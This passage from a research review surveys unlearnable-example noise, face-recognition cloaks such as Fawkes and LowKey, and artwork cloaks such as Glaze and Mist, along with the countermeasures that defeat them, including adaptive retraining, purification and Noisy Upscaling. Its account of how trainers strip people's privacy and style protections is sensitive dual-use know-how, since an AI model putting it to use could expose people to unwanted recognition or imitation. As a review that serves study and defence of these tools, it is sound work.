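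Their method, progressive staged training, watches for the moment of collapse. Noise makes the network's internal features fall into unusually tight, well-separated clusters, one for each class. After each pass, the trainer measures this clustering, and if it exceeds a threshold, goes back to the previous checkpoint and slows the early layers. For layer *i* of *l*, after *τ* alarms, the learning rate is multiplied by

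*α*ᵢ = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp( *i*/(*βτ*) − *l* ))

The factor is near zero for layers well below *βτl* and near one for layers well above it. With *β* = 0.5, the setting for CIFAR-10, a single alarm nearly stops learning in the first half of the network.

The full version adds colour changes and a final round of ordinary training. It raised average accuracy across six network designs from 22% to 89% on error-minimizing noise, and from 28% to 78% on robust error-minimizing noise. They account for part of the gain, since ResNet-18 reached 60% on error-minimizing noise with colour changes but no staging. Dang and colleagues also tested noise designed using staged training. This made error-minimizing noise less effective, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way reached 92%.

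### Diffusion purification and the blurred pictures

A trainer can purify protected pictures with a diffusion model without knowing what the protector's noise looks like. AVATAR, which Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie published in 2024, builds on an earlier purifier for adversarial examples. It adds enough random noise to each picture to drown out the perturbation, and then a diffusion model reconstructs the picture step by step. The trainer needs a diffusion model trained on similar pictures, and Wang, Ni and colleagues consider this requirement the main drawback of purification.

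ECLIPSE is a later purifier of this kind. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, models trained on data it had purified reached at least 82% test accuracy for ten of twelve protections. The exceptions were one-pixel shortcut, at 61%, and CUDA's class-wise blur, at 34%.

CUDA had also withstood the other general countermeasures. Adversarial training reached 49% accuracy on it, JPEG 43%, UEraser 41% and orthogonal projection 29%. This is probably because these methods suit faint patterns on top of a picture, whereas a blur alters the picture's own edges. Trainers needed countermeasures aimed at blur to recover the blurred sets. Besides Kim and Sandoval-Segura's sharpening and filtering, these include COIN, a 2025 method that applies a random matrix transformation to each picture to disrupt the class filter's pattern. COIN raised accuracy on CUDA from 25% to 72%. It did almost nothing against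 error-minimizing noise, where accuracy stayed at 19%, so a trainer has to know or guess that the pictures are blurred.

### Starting from a pretrained model

All of these countermeasures require some effort from the trainer, but starting from a pretrained network, one that has already learned from other pictures, is ordinary practice and weakens most protections by accident. In 2023, Qin and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 66% accuracy after training on pictures with error-minimizing noise, compared with 22% for one trained from scratch. They had enlarged the pictures to suit the pretrained network, but enlarging them without pretraining gave only 34%.

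Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested six protections on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and allowed all its layers to change. The model reached 84% accuracy when trained on clean pictures, 62% with error-minimizing noise and 74% with robust error-minimizing noise. It reached 83% with a method designed to carry over between training set-ups, which therefore gave almost no protection. Only one of the six, a method based on game theory, kept accuracy low, at 23%, but accuracy rose to 71% on the larger ResNet-50.

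The reason seems to be that the noise works by being easier for a network to use than the pictures' content. A network that already detects fur and wheels can connect them to the labels about as quickly as it can learn the noise. Accuracy fell as Li, Xu and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with untrained ones. They also found that a pretrained network's weights moved about as far on error-minimizing noise as on clean pictures, whereas an untrained network's weights hardly moved.

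Freezing the early layers of a pretrained network can also keep out almost all of the noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues compared the features that a frozen pretrained network computes from a clean picture and from its protected version, and in the early stages the cosine similarity was above 0.98. They explain that early layers respond to the coarse structure of natural pictures, while the noise has relatively more fine detail. This is compatible with Liu, Zhao and Larson's description of error-minimizing noise as coarse, because Wang, Ni and colleagues measure the noise relative to natural pictures, which are coarser still.

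Protectors can try to counter trainers who start from pretrained weights by designing the noise on a pretrained surrogate model. In Li, Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of models trained on the protected data only from 62% to 60% for error-minimizing noise, but from 74% to 56% for robust error-minimizing noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues got accuracy down to 28% when the protector and the trainer used the same pretrained weights. Accuracy was 45% or more when the weights differed, and a protector can't know which weights a trainer will download.

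Two newer methods change the objective instead. Li, Xu and colleagues' method, BAIT, makes noise strong enough to override the content. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the surrogate on pictures with their own class's noise and their true labels, so that a cat picture with cat noise counts as "cat".
2. Adjust the noise so that it imposes its label on pictures from other classes, so that a cat picture with truck noise counts as "truck".

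The wrong class is at first the one the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one, then a random one, and finally the least similar one. On the pretrained ResNet-18, BAIT held accuracy to 14%, and to 27% or less under JPEG compression down to a quality of 20. At a quality of 10, accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 74% for clean pictures compressed just as hard. Li, Xu and colleagues object that compression this strong visibly damages the pictures, but a trainer only needs to learn from them, and 68% is 16 points below the accuracy from uncompressed clean pictures. The team tested BAIT against compression and common augmentations, but not against a trainer who knew how it works. Such a trainer might begin by averaging the pictures in each class, since BAIT uses one pattern per class.

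Wang, Ni and colleagues try to make the noise resemble natural variation so that it passes through the early layers. While designing the noise, they penalise the surrogate if its early features differ from those of a frozen reference network on the clean picture. They compare which features respond together, not where in the picture they respond. On models pretrained on ImageNet with their early layers frozen, their noise held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 33%, compared with 47% to 67% for seven other methods.

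They also tried a harder trainer, whose early layers had extra pretraining to recognise objects. Accuracy on their noise rose to 47%, and to 55% with the strongest version of that pretraining. This is a partial adaptive test, since it exploits the weakness they had found in earlier noise. They did not test purification or adversarial training.

### DUNE and the position in 2026

DUNE, a protection by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, combines fine noise with a colour shift. The noise, of up to 8/255, pushes each picture towards a wrong class, always the one three places further along the list. The colour shift slightly changes the brightness of red, green and blue, with one shift for each class. They design both on an ensemble of five surrogate models. Each part helps against a countermeasure that weakens the other. When the noise was used without the colour shift or the ensemble, JPEG compression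 restored accuracy to 81%, and when the colour shift was used alone, converting the pictures to grayscale restored it to 71%.

These are the accuracies they measured for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for DUNE and five of its twelve rivals:

| Countermeasure | Error-minimizing | Robust error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | Autoregressive | CUDA | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 26% | 31% | 12% | 25% | 13% |
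| Adversarial training | 70% | 59% | 83% | 84% | 49% | 25% |
| UEraser | 82% | 43% | 66% | 46% | 41% | 20% |
| Orthogonal projection | 64% | 30% | 46% | 29% | 29% | 13% |
| Grayscale | 89% | 66% | 21% | 39% | 23% | 10% |
| JPEG | 79% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 43% | 29% |
| ECLIPSE (diffusion) | 82% | 82% | 86% | 87% | 34% | 57% |
| COIN | 19% | 32% | 78% | 34% | 72% | 19% |

DUNE's average test accuracy was 23.29% with ResNet-18 and 22.77% with VGG-19. The abstract's "a lower average test accuracy of 14.95% to 50.82%" refers to how many percentage points DUNE's average was below those of its rivals, not DUNE's own accuracy. The smallest gap is 37.72 − 22.77 = 14.95, with VGG-19, and the largest is 74.11 − 23.29 = 50.82, with ResNet-18. The averages include the run without any countermeasure. Leaving it out raises DUNE's ResNet-18 average to 24.7%.

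A trainer needs only one countermeasure that works, so an average over countermeasures is a poor measure of protection. DUNE is still the best of the thirteen when each scheme is judged by the countermeasure that works best against it. The most that any single countermeasure restored against DUNE was 57%, while each of the twelve older schemes had at least one that restored 72% or more. Part of DUNE's advantage may come from changing the pictures more, since it limits the colour shift by measures of visual similarity instead of the 8/255 rule.

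Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who designed DUNE, tested it against trainers who knew about both of its parts. Accuracy stayed below 30% when trainers added random colour shifts and random noise during training, and was somewhat higher with adversarial training and colour shifts. A simpler method, normalising each picture's colour channels, which largely cancels a brightness shift, and then applying JPEG compression, raised accuracy to 68%. These two standard operations recovered most of the accuracy DUNE had removed, though not all of it.

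### What the trainer has to know and pay

JPEG compression, UEraser and diffusion purification work without knowledge of the perturbation, but none works on every perturbation. Adversarial training needs a suitable radius, orthogonal projection works only against linear noise, grayscale works only against noise that relies on colour, and COIN is useful mainly against blur. Running times also differ. In the table below, the accuracies for compression and adversarial training come from Liu, Zhao and Larson, those for UEraser from Qin and colleagues, and those for staged training from Dang and colleagues, who also timed the last three methods.

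| Countermeasure | Accuracy on clean pictures, without and with it | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 95%, 85% | About the same |
| Grayscale | 95%, 92% | About the same |
| Adversarial training | 95%, 85% | About 7 times |
| UEraser | 95%, 94% | About 2 times |
| Staged training, full version | 93%, 93% | About 4 to 5 times |

Even the slowest of these methods takes only hours on collections of this size. Dang and colleagues measured about five hours for adversarial training on a machine with eight GPUs. The computing time would matter more to someone training a large model from scratch, who might use compression instead and accept the lost accuracy.

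A trainer who doesn't know which perturbation was used can try several countermeasures and keep the one that scores best on a small set of clean pictures. Dang and colleagues found that 20 clean pictures were enough to choose the settings for staged training. Comparing different countermeasures would take more, perhaps a few hundred, which a trainer could photograph and label in a day or two.

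## Why did cloaking faces against recognition systems fail?

Unlearnable examples interfere with a network's training, but most face-recognition systems are never trained on the people they are used to identify. The operator takes a network already trained to compare faces and applies it to whatever photographs the operator has collected. A cloak therefore has to make that network, and every network the operator adopts later, misread the protected photographs.

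### How a system matches a face

A recognition system first detects the face in a photograph, aligns the eyes, nose and mouth to standard positions, and crops out the rest. A network called a feature extractor then turns the cropped image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. The network is trained to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart.

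The operator stores these vectors with names attached. Given a new photograph *x* and a feature extractor *g*, the simplest system finds the stored photograph *x*′ that minimises ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖ and returns its name. This is called nearest-neighbour matching. To add a person, the operator only has to store another vector. In this section, "the trainer" includes anyone who runs such a system, even if they train nothing themselves.

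*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) calls the stored photographs the gallery and the new one the probe. Gallery pictures often come from social media, where people can cloak them before posting. Probes may come from a street camera, which the person can't control. The cloak has to move the gallery vectors so far from the person's real features that the vector of an ordinary probe is closer to someone else's.

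### Fawkes and LowKey

The 2020 program that started this line of work was Fawkes. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe how it moves a person's features towards those of a target person, *T*. The program draws several candidates from a public collection, averages each one's feature vectors, and picks the candidate least like the user. It then pairs each of the user's photographs *x* with a photograph *x*_T of the target and searches for a cloak *δ*:

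min over *δ* of Dist( Φ(*x*_T), Φ(*x* ⊕ *δ*) ), with |*δ*| < *ρ*

Here Φ is the surrogate feature extractor, *x* ⊕ *δ* is the cloaked photograph, and *ρ* limits how much the photograph may visibly change. Fawkes measures that change with DSSIM, an index of how different two pictures look, and usually sets *ρ* to 0.007.

A cloak can work even if the person it imitates isn't in the recognition system's database. Suppose the system has only cloaked photographs of Alice, and their feature vectors are all close to an actor's. A clean photograph of her still produces a vector far from those, so the system will probably match it to a stranger. This works better when the database includes more people. In one test, cloaks succeeded 68% of the time when the database held two people and over 99% of the time when it held more than six.

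Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection, whether the trainer reused an existing extractor or trained a new one. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of a co-author to recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, then tested each service on 32 uncloaked ones. Cloaks made with an ordinary surrogate protected 34% of the test photographs on Amazon and none on Face++. Cloaks made with an adversarially trained surrogate protected all 32 on all three services.

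Fawkes's protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a person's photographs in the training data were uncloaked, and to 64% when the trainer's feature extractor was much more robust than the surrogate used to make the cloaks. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a later workaround could expose photographs people had already released.

LowKey has no target person. It pushes a photograph's features away from their original position in whichever direction takes them furthest:

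max over *x*′ of (1/2*n*) Σᵢ [ ‖*f*ᵢ(*A*(*x*)) − *f*ᵢ(*A*(*x*′))‖² + ‖*f*ᵢ(*A*(*x*)) − *f*ᵢ(*A*(*G*(*x*′)))‖² ] − *α* · LPIPS(*x*, *x*′)

The *f*ᵢ are *n* = 4 surrogate extractors, so the cloak can't depend on the quirks of any one of them. *A* detects, aligns and crops the face as a real system would. *G* blurs the picture, so the cloak has to survive smoothing. LPIPS penalises visible change.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on a much larger gallery, with over 100,000 photographs of 530 celebrities and, for Amazon, a million photographs of other people. They protected 100 of the celebrities and measured how often each service still recognised them:

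| Service and measure | Clean gallery | Gallery cloaked with Fawkes | Gallery cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among 50 best matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes's perfect score with one co-author poorly predicted its performance on a large gallery. Police often want a list of suspects rather than a single name, and Fawkes did almost nothing to keep people off a list of 50.

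Fawkes was still the best-known tool. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), people had downloaded it more than 500,000 times by April 2021 and 840,000 times by May 2022, when its developers last updated it. It was still available in early 2026.

### Training on the tool's own output

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes (v0.3, the original release of July 2020, and v1.0, the April 2021 update). They used FaceScrub, which contains more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, they chose one celebrity, placed cloaked versions of 70% of that person's photographs in the gallery, and left everyone else's photographs clean. The system then had to identify the person in the remaining 30%, which were unaltered, by nearest-neighbour matching. They repeated this with 20 different people and averaged the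 error rate, the share of test photographs matched to the wrong person.

When a trainer used the WebFace extractor and took no countermeasures, the recognition system misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the cloaking tool. The error rate for unprotected people was 8%.

The adaptive trainer relied on the fact that anyone could run the tools. This is black-box access, meaning that the trainer can put pictures in and collect the results without knowing how the tool works. The trainer proceeded as follows:

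1. Collect labelled, clean photographs of 265 other celebrities.
2. Run the tools on them, which gives pairs of clean and cloaked photographs with known names. The researchers used Fawkes v0.3 on all 265 people, LowKey on 150 and Fawkes v1.0 on 50.
3. Add a temporary layer to WebFace that predicts one of the 265 names, and train the whole network to give both pictures in a pair the same name.
4. Discard the temporary layer and use the retrained extractor on everybody.

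The training in step 3 took only 500 batches of 32 pictures each. Afterwards, the system recognised protected people as reliably as everyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a review of the work in ICLR Blogposts, puts the error rate at 5% to 8%. The same extractor also resisted the cloaks on a second collection of pictures, showing 150 celebrities, without any training on those pictures.

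Fawkes's developers had considered a similar countermeasure. In 2020, the chief executive of Clearview AI, a company that had scraped billions of photographs, suggested using Fawkes to improve its model. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, replied in an article by UChicago CS, his university department, that training on cloaked images would corrupt the model because the company wouldn't know which photographs people had cloaked. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' trainer doesn't need that information, because it makes its own cloaked copies of the scraped photographs. Its task is also easier than ordinary adversarial training, because a cloak stays the same once posted, whereas the noise in adversarial training keeps changing in response to the model.

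A trainer can also detect cloaked photographs. The researchers trained a small image network on clean and cloaked pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. It correctly classified 99.8% of pictures for LowKey and for Fawkes's strongest setting, and 99.1% for Fawkes's weakest. A detector trained only on Fawkes was 99.4% accurate on LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey was just 72% accurate on Fawkes. The trainer could use a detector to discard cloaked photographs when clean ones exist, or to single out people who are trying to hide.

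### New extractors that ignored the cloaks

The oblivious trainer simply switches to another extractor. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried seven, none of which had any training against cloaks. In the table, "worked" means that the tool substantially raised the error rate:

| Feature extractor | Fawkes v0.3 | Fawkes v1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Failed | Worked | Worked |
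| Celeb1M | Failed | Worked (100% error) | Worked |
| MagFace | Failed | Failed | Worked |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | Failed | Failed | Failed (16% error) |

Each version of Fawkes worked best against the extractor its designers had used as a surrogate, which was WebFace for v0.3 and Celeb1M for v1.0. A cloak shifts a picture in directions that strongly affect the surrogate's output. An extractor with different training may respond little to those directions and so place the cloaked picture close to the clean one.

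MagFace is a face recogniser with a newer training objective. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned by matching images with text and was not built for faces. Even so, its error rate was 17% on clean photographs and rose only to 29% under LowKey. Further training on faces improved its accuracy but removed most of this robustness, so the researchers averaged the weights of the retrained model (60%) and the original (40%). The averaged model had an error rate of 8% on clean photographs and 16% under LowKey. They seem to have chosen the mixture with robustness in mind, so this trainer was not completely oblivious.

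The dates also weaken the claim that later models defeated earlier tools. CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, and MagFace appeared a month before Fawkes v1.0. Fawkes v0.3 came before MagFace, but it failed on much older extractors too. These results mainly show that the cloaks didn't work against methods their designers hadn't used.

A side experiment on ordinary object recognition gives better evidence of how perturbations hold up over time. The researchers perturbed pictures to fool four leading networks from 2015, then showed them to later networks. The original four never had the right answer among their top five guesses. A network from December 2015 did for 36% of the pictures, and one from October 2020 did for 86%, compared with 97% on clean pictures. The improvement wasn't perfectly steady, but it happened without anyone designing the later networks to resist these perturbations.

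A trainer can also make a system robust to cloaks without losing accuracy. The system can use its most accurate extractor by default and switch to a more robust one only when the best match is weak. With the threshold set so that fewer than 2% of clean photographs needed both extractors, this arrangement matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy and still resisted the cloaks.

### The trainer moves last

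Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that there can be no arms race between these tools and recognition systems, and they use a game to explain why. The tools' developers expected to keep improving them as recognition systems changed, and UChicago CS described the developers' contest with Microsoft as a "cat-and-mouse arms race".

In the usual, static version of the game, the protector releases cloaked photographs once, and the trainer builds a model from them and tests it on clean photographs. The dynamic version has many rounds. In round *i*, the protector cloaks some new photographs with the best tool available (Attackᵢ). The trainer adds them to the photographs already collected, chooses a training method (trainᵢ), and tries to recognise the person. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the protector can't change photographs that the trainer already has.

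The trainer only has to succeed once. If a method found in round *i* resists every tool people used before then, the trainer can use it on the photographs from those earlier rounds. A better cloak in round *i* + 1 makes no difference, because the trainer can ignore the newer photographs it protects. For a cloak to last, Attackⱼ has to defeat trainᵢ for every *i* ≥ *j* until the person's face has changed too much for the old photographs to be useful.

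The researchers tested the case of a person who had cloaked half their photographs with Fawkes v0.3 and half with v1.0. Celeb1M, which v1.0 fooled completely when used alone, had an error rate of only 6% on this mix. With nearest-neighbour matching, the trainer needs only one usable photograph close to the probe, so the better-protected half doesn't help. For the same reason, a single uncloaked photograph sharply reduced protection. Zhao had argued in 2020 that a person's cloaked photographs would eventually outnumber the old ones, but outnumbering them doesn't protect against a system that looks for the closest match.

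Emily Wenger, one of Fawkes's developers, said Microsoft's service also "suddenly somehow became robust" to their cloaked images in early 2021, NDTV reported. According to BGR, the Fawkes team saw evidence of adversarial training against the program and quickly patched it. The patch could help with new photographs but not with copies already scraped.

Most people are in an even weaker position, because they posted uncloaked photographs before these tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a trainer could use only those photographs. They conclude that people need legislation, and warn that false confidence in cloaks could lead some to post pictures they would otherwise keep private.

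Someone who disguises their face in front of a camera can still adapt the disguise to the recognition system in use. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) design patterns to wear on the face. In simulations, these patterns substantially reduced the accuracy of every recogniser tested.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The argument depends on old photographs staying useful. According to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, a face stays recognisable for ten years, and computer vision advances a lot in that time. If faces changed beyond recognition every year or two, the trainer would need recent pictures and would have to overcome the newest cloak. Retroactive matching may work less well for children, whose faces change faster, but the tests used photographs of celebrities and don't show how large the difference would be.

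If nobody has scraped a photograph, its owner can still take it down or replace it with a better-cloaked version. But the owner usually can't know whether anyone has copied it, and a single copied photograph may be enough for a system to recognize them. The option is also of little use because a photograph that no trainer ever collects doesn't need a cloak.

Randomizing each person's cloak with their own secret might stop the adaptive trainer, because learning to ignore other people's cloaks might not help with theirs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues leave the design of such a cloak as an open problem. Fawkes v1.0 added randomness by varying the models it used, according to the release notes in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), but the adaptive trainer still defeated it. This is unsurprising, since a trainer who runs the tool on enough pictures can sample the same kind of variation.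 Even a cloak with secret randomness could fail if the trainer switched to a new extractor.

The tests were also limited to curated, already aligned celebrity photographs, with only one protected person at a time. Some of the test conditions helped the protector, since the cloak didn't have to survive unknown image processing and the system had to get the name right on its first guess. ICLR Blogposts accept the main finding but note that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to treat it as final, and argue that a temporary technical protection would still be useful because laws change slowly.

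### Newer cloaks and stricter tests

Some later research has found weaknesses in face cloaks that exist even if the trainer doesn't adapt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, observed that earlier tools move all of a person's photographs to roughly the same wrong place in the recognition model's feature space. Cloaked photographs can therefore still be found by searching with another cloaked photograph, though not with an uncloaked one, and someone looking a person up might well start from a cloaked photograph they found online.

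Protego adds a penalty during design that pushes a person's cloaked photographs away from each other as well as from the clean ones. The researchers counted how many of a person's *K* stored photographs appeared among the top *K* search results. With no protection, a recogniser they hadn't used to design the cloaks found 72%. This fell to about 1% or less when they cloaked only the search photographs or only the stored ones, and to 18% when they cloaked both. The trainer in these tests used an existing recogniser and didn't retrain it on photographs cloaked with Protego.

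Other work tries to make cloaks easier to use. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, which generates a few synthetic pictures of a person from one photograph and designs a single mask for all their pictures. Averaged over six recognisers, it prevented a correct first match 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 77% to 82% for the best earlier reusable masks. But because the mask stays the same, one leaked original could expose it, as with class-wise noise.

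Even the success rates reported in this literature may be too high. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined how thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026 were evaluated. Real systems align and crop the face, but for methods published after 2021, none of the evaluation code they could read aligned it. Most evaluations gave the recogniser the whole photograph or a rough crop around the face.

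They then scored the same protected files with and without face alignment, counting a success when the recogniser no longer matched a protected photograph to the clean original. A standard attack succeeded 55% of the time on whole photographs and 24% after alignment. The success rate of a stronger attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell only from 93% to 86%. On three modern recognisers that neither attack had used as a surrogate, the standard attack lost at least 90% of its measured protection and the stronger one lost between 20% and 69%. Resizing was the main cause. Alignment enlarges the face and samples its pixels at different points, which disrupts noise designed for the whole picture.

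Many of the methods had also copied the same four similarity thresholds from earlier code. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that on whole photographs these thresholds accepted 2.3% to 5.4% of pairs of different people as matches, instead of the intended 1%, which made impersonation look easier than it was. When they corrected the thresholds in their own runs of two published methods, the impersonation success rate fell from about 31% to 14%.

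The alignment problem is fixable. When Parlayıcı and colleagues designed the noise to account for alignment, as LowKey had done in 2021, success after alignment rose to 75% for the standard attack and 98% for the stronger one. Such cloaks are better suited to current systems, but a trainer can still retrain on the tool's output or wait for another extractor.

*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) designs the cloak against a simulated trainer who tries to restore the original face. A secret key lets the owner undo the cloak. The method holds up better against the restoration attacks it was tested against, but a real trainer can choose a different attack after the photograph is online.

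## Do cloaks stop generative models from copying an artist's style?

In September 2022, professional artists asked the University of Chicago group behind Fawkes for help because people were using image generators to make new pictures in living artists' styles. The group built Glaze, a program that cloaks artworks. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a style cloak has an advantage over a face cloak. A face-recognition system only has to return the right name, but an imitation has to look good and pass for the artist's work, so a cloak that spoils it only slightly may be enough.

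### How a generator picks up a style

Stable Diffusion, the open image generator that most imitators used at the time, combines an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a picture. To make a new picture, the denoiser starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step, guided by a written prompt, and the decoder converts the result into a picture.

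If the generator's training data included many pictures labelled with an artist's name, putting that name in a prompt is enough to imitate the artist. Most working artists aren't famous enough for this, so the trainer fine-tunes the generator, which means training it further on a few of the artist's works:

1. Download some works. Shan and colleagues put the number needed at about 20, though Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, imitated styles from a single picture.
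2. Caption each work with an automatic captioning program and add the artist's name to the caption.
3. Encode each work, add random noise, and train the denoiser to predict that noise.
4. Ask the fine-tuned model for any subject, with the artist's name in the prompt.

The training in step 3 adjusts the denoiser's weights *θ* to minimise the average of

‖*ε* − *ε*_θ(*z*_t, *t*, *c*)‖²

where *ε* is the added noise, *z*_t is the encoded picture with noise level *t*, *c* is the caption and *ε*_θ is the denoiser's prediction. In Shan and colleagues' tests, the process took 18 minutes on average on a low-end consumer graphics card. People were already doing this without permission. In one early case, a Reddit user released a model that imitated the illustrator Hollie Mengert.

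### How Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth interfere

Shan and colleagues first tried Fawkes and LowKey on artworks, and both did poorly even when the cloaks were easy to see. A face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, whereas a generator's encoder has to keep everything the decoder needs to redraw the picture. A cloak that shifts all of these features at once wastes most of its visible change on objects and their positions. Glaze tries to shift only the style, as follows:

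1. Choose a target style. Glaze encodes the artist's works and averages the results, does the same for a large set of other styles (1,119 in the tests), and ranks those styles by their distance from the artist's. It picks one at random from between the 50th and 75th percentiles.
2. Redraw each work in the target style with an existing style-transfer model, which keeps the subject and layout much the same.
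3. Search for a cloak *δ* that makes the encoder treat the original work *x* like the redrawn one:

min over *δ* of ‖Φ(*x* + *δ*) − Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*))‖² + *α* · max( LPIPS(*x* + *δ*, *x*) − *p*, 0 )

Here Φ is the encoder, and Ω(*x*, *T*) is the work redrawn in target style *T*. LPIPS measures visible change, as in LowKey, and *p* is the limit on it, usually 0.05. *α* weights the second term, which is zero until the cloak exceeds that limit. The redrawn work shows the same thing as the original, so the two differ mostly in style. A generator trained on the cloaked works should therefore associate the artist's name with a mixture of the two styles. Making one cloak took about a minute on a graphics card, or seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

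Mist, another tool from 2023, doesn't use a target style. The version that outside researchers later tested moves the encoding of every work towards that of one unrelated image and changes no pixel value by more than 8/255.

Anti-DreamBooth searches for noise that makes the denoiser's predictions as wrong as possible. It was meant to stop people from generating fake pictures of a particular person, but it also disrupts style imitation. Noise designed for the original denoiser would soon lose its effect, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The protector therefore alternates between fine-tuning a surrogate model for a few steps and updating the noise to increase the surrogate's error. This resembles the min-min procedure for unlearnable examples, except that the noise raises the loss instead of lowering it.

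### Glaze's first user studies

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists, some of whom also took part in a longer follow-up. For each attempted imitation, participants saw four of the artist's own works and four generated ones, and rated the protection on a five-point scale. They rated it successful 4% of the time when the trainer used uncloaked works by historical artists, and 93% of the time when the works were cloaked. The results for four living artists were about the same. Of the participants, 92% said they were willing to post cloaked art on their own websites.

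The protection also seemed to withstand countermeasures. It succeeded in 87% of ratings when artists cloaked only a quarter of their works, and in at least 85% when the trainer added noise or JPEG compression and then tried to repair the damage. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had defeated Fawkes by retraining on the tool's own output, but the same method left Glaze's success rate at about 89%. The retraining made the generator less sensitive to the cloaks, but it also worsened the generator's pictures, and artists counted a bad picture as a success for Glaze.

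By June 2023, people had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times. Shan and colleagues told users that it wasn't a permanent solution and that a later method could expose art they had already posted.

### What happened with simple image processing

IMPRESS, published in late 2023, was the first purifier aimed at style cloaks. A cloaked picture tends to come out altered when a generator encodes and decodes it. IMPRESS adjusts the picture until this no longer happens, while keeping it close to the version the artist posted. The Glaze team ran the code and reported in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that IMPRESS had little effect for artists whose work the generator hadn't already learned well. They also objected to its evaluation, including the use of automatic scores instead of human judges.

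Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, designed a test that met both objections. They used Glaze 1.1.1 at its highest setting, Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth on 18 works by each of ten artists, five historical and five living. They assumed that every work the trainer could find was cloaked. The trainer fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a standard public script, either directly on the cloaked works or after one of these countermeasures:

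- **Gaussian noise** adds a little random noise to each picture.
- **DiffPure** adds noise and has a second diffusion model remove it.
- **Noisy Upscaling** adds noise and then runs a program that enlarges pictures and fills in detail.
- **IMPRESS++** extends IMPRESS with extra clean-up before and after the picture is generated.

For ten prompts per artist, paid online judges compared a picture from the model trained on cloaked art with one from a model trained on the originals. Five people judged each pair, once for quality and once for style. These are the percentages of judgements that favoured the imitation from cloaked art, so 50% means that judges had no preference on average:

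| Cloak and question | No countermeasure | Gaussian noise | DiffPure | IMPRESS++ | Noisy Upscaling | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze, style | 31% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 42% | 51% |
| Glaze, quality | 22% | 30% | 32% | 35% | 39% | 57% |
| Mist, style | 19% | 35% | 37% | 32% | 44% | 53% |
| Mist, quality | 9% | 21% | 36% | 37% | 43% | 62% |
| Anti-DreamBooth, style | 22% | 31% | 31% | 29% | 44% | 52% |
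| Anti-DreamBooth, quality | 12% | 21% | 27% | 32% | 45% | 57% |

Noisy Upscaling brought every cloak to within about ten points of having no effect. The Glaze team had tested a very similar method, which compressed the picture as a JPEG before enlarging it, and found that Glaze still worked. Hönig and colleagues found that the enlarging program magnifies the marks left by compression. Noisy Upscaling adds random noise instead, which the program removes well because it was trained on pictures with that kind of noise. Removing the noise also removes most of the cloak.

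In the last column, the trainer can choose from four countermeasures for each picture, while the comparison model gets only one attempt. If the cloaks had no effect and judges were perfectly consistent, the best of four similar pictures would beat a single one about 80% of the time. The actual scores were 51% to 62%, so the cloaks may still have had some effect. Even so, the scores show that a trainer willing to make several attempts can get a picture at least as good as a single attempt from a model trained on unprotected art, which may be all the trainer wants.

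Models imitated Glaze-protected art better than Shan and colleagues' studies had suggested, even when the trainer used no countermeasure. Judges preferred these imitations on style 31% of the time, while Hönig and colleagues calculated that the original study implied at most 10%. The Glaze team shared its fine-tuning script, which used an older version of Stable Diffusion than the paper described and produced worse imitations even from unprotected art.

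The judges weren't artists. Most of the artists that Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. Artists might notice flaws that these judges missed, but the judges may be more like the people who buy digital art.

### The Glaze team's reply

The researchers had shared their results before publication, and the Glaze team released version 2.1 in response. In its note on the attack, the Glaze Project confirms that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It describes the changes in 2.1 as "short term tweaks" that make the cloak more resistant, and promises a stronger update. Version 2.2 has since added support for newer graphics cards, according to the Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*.

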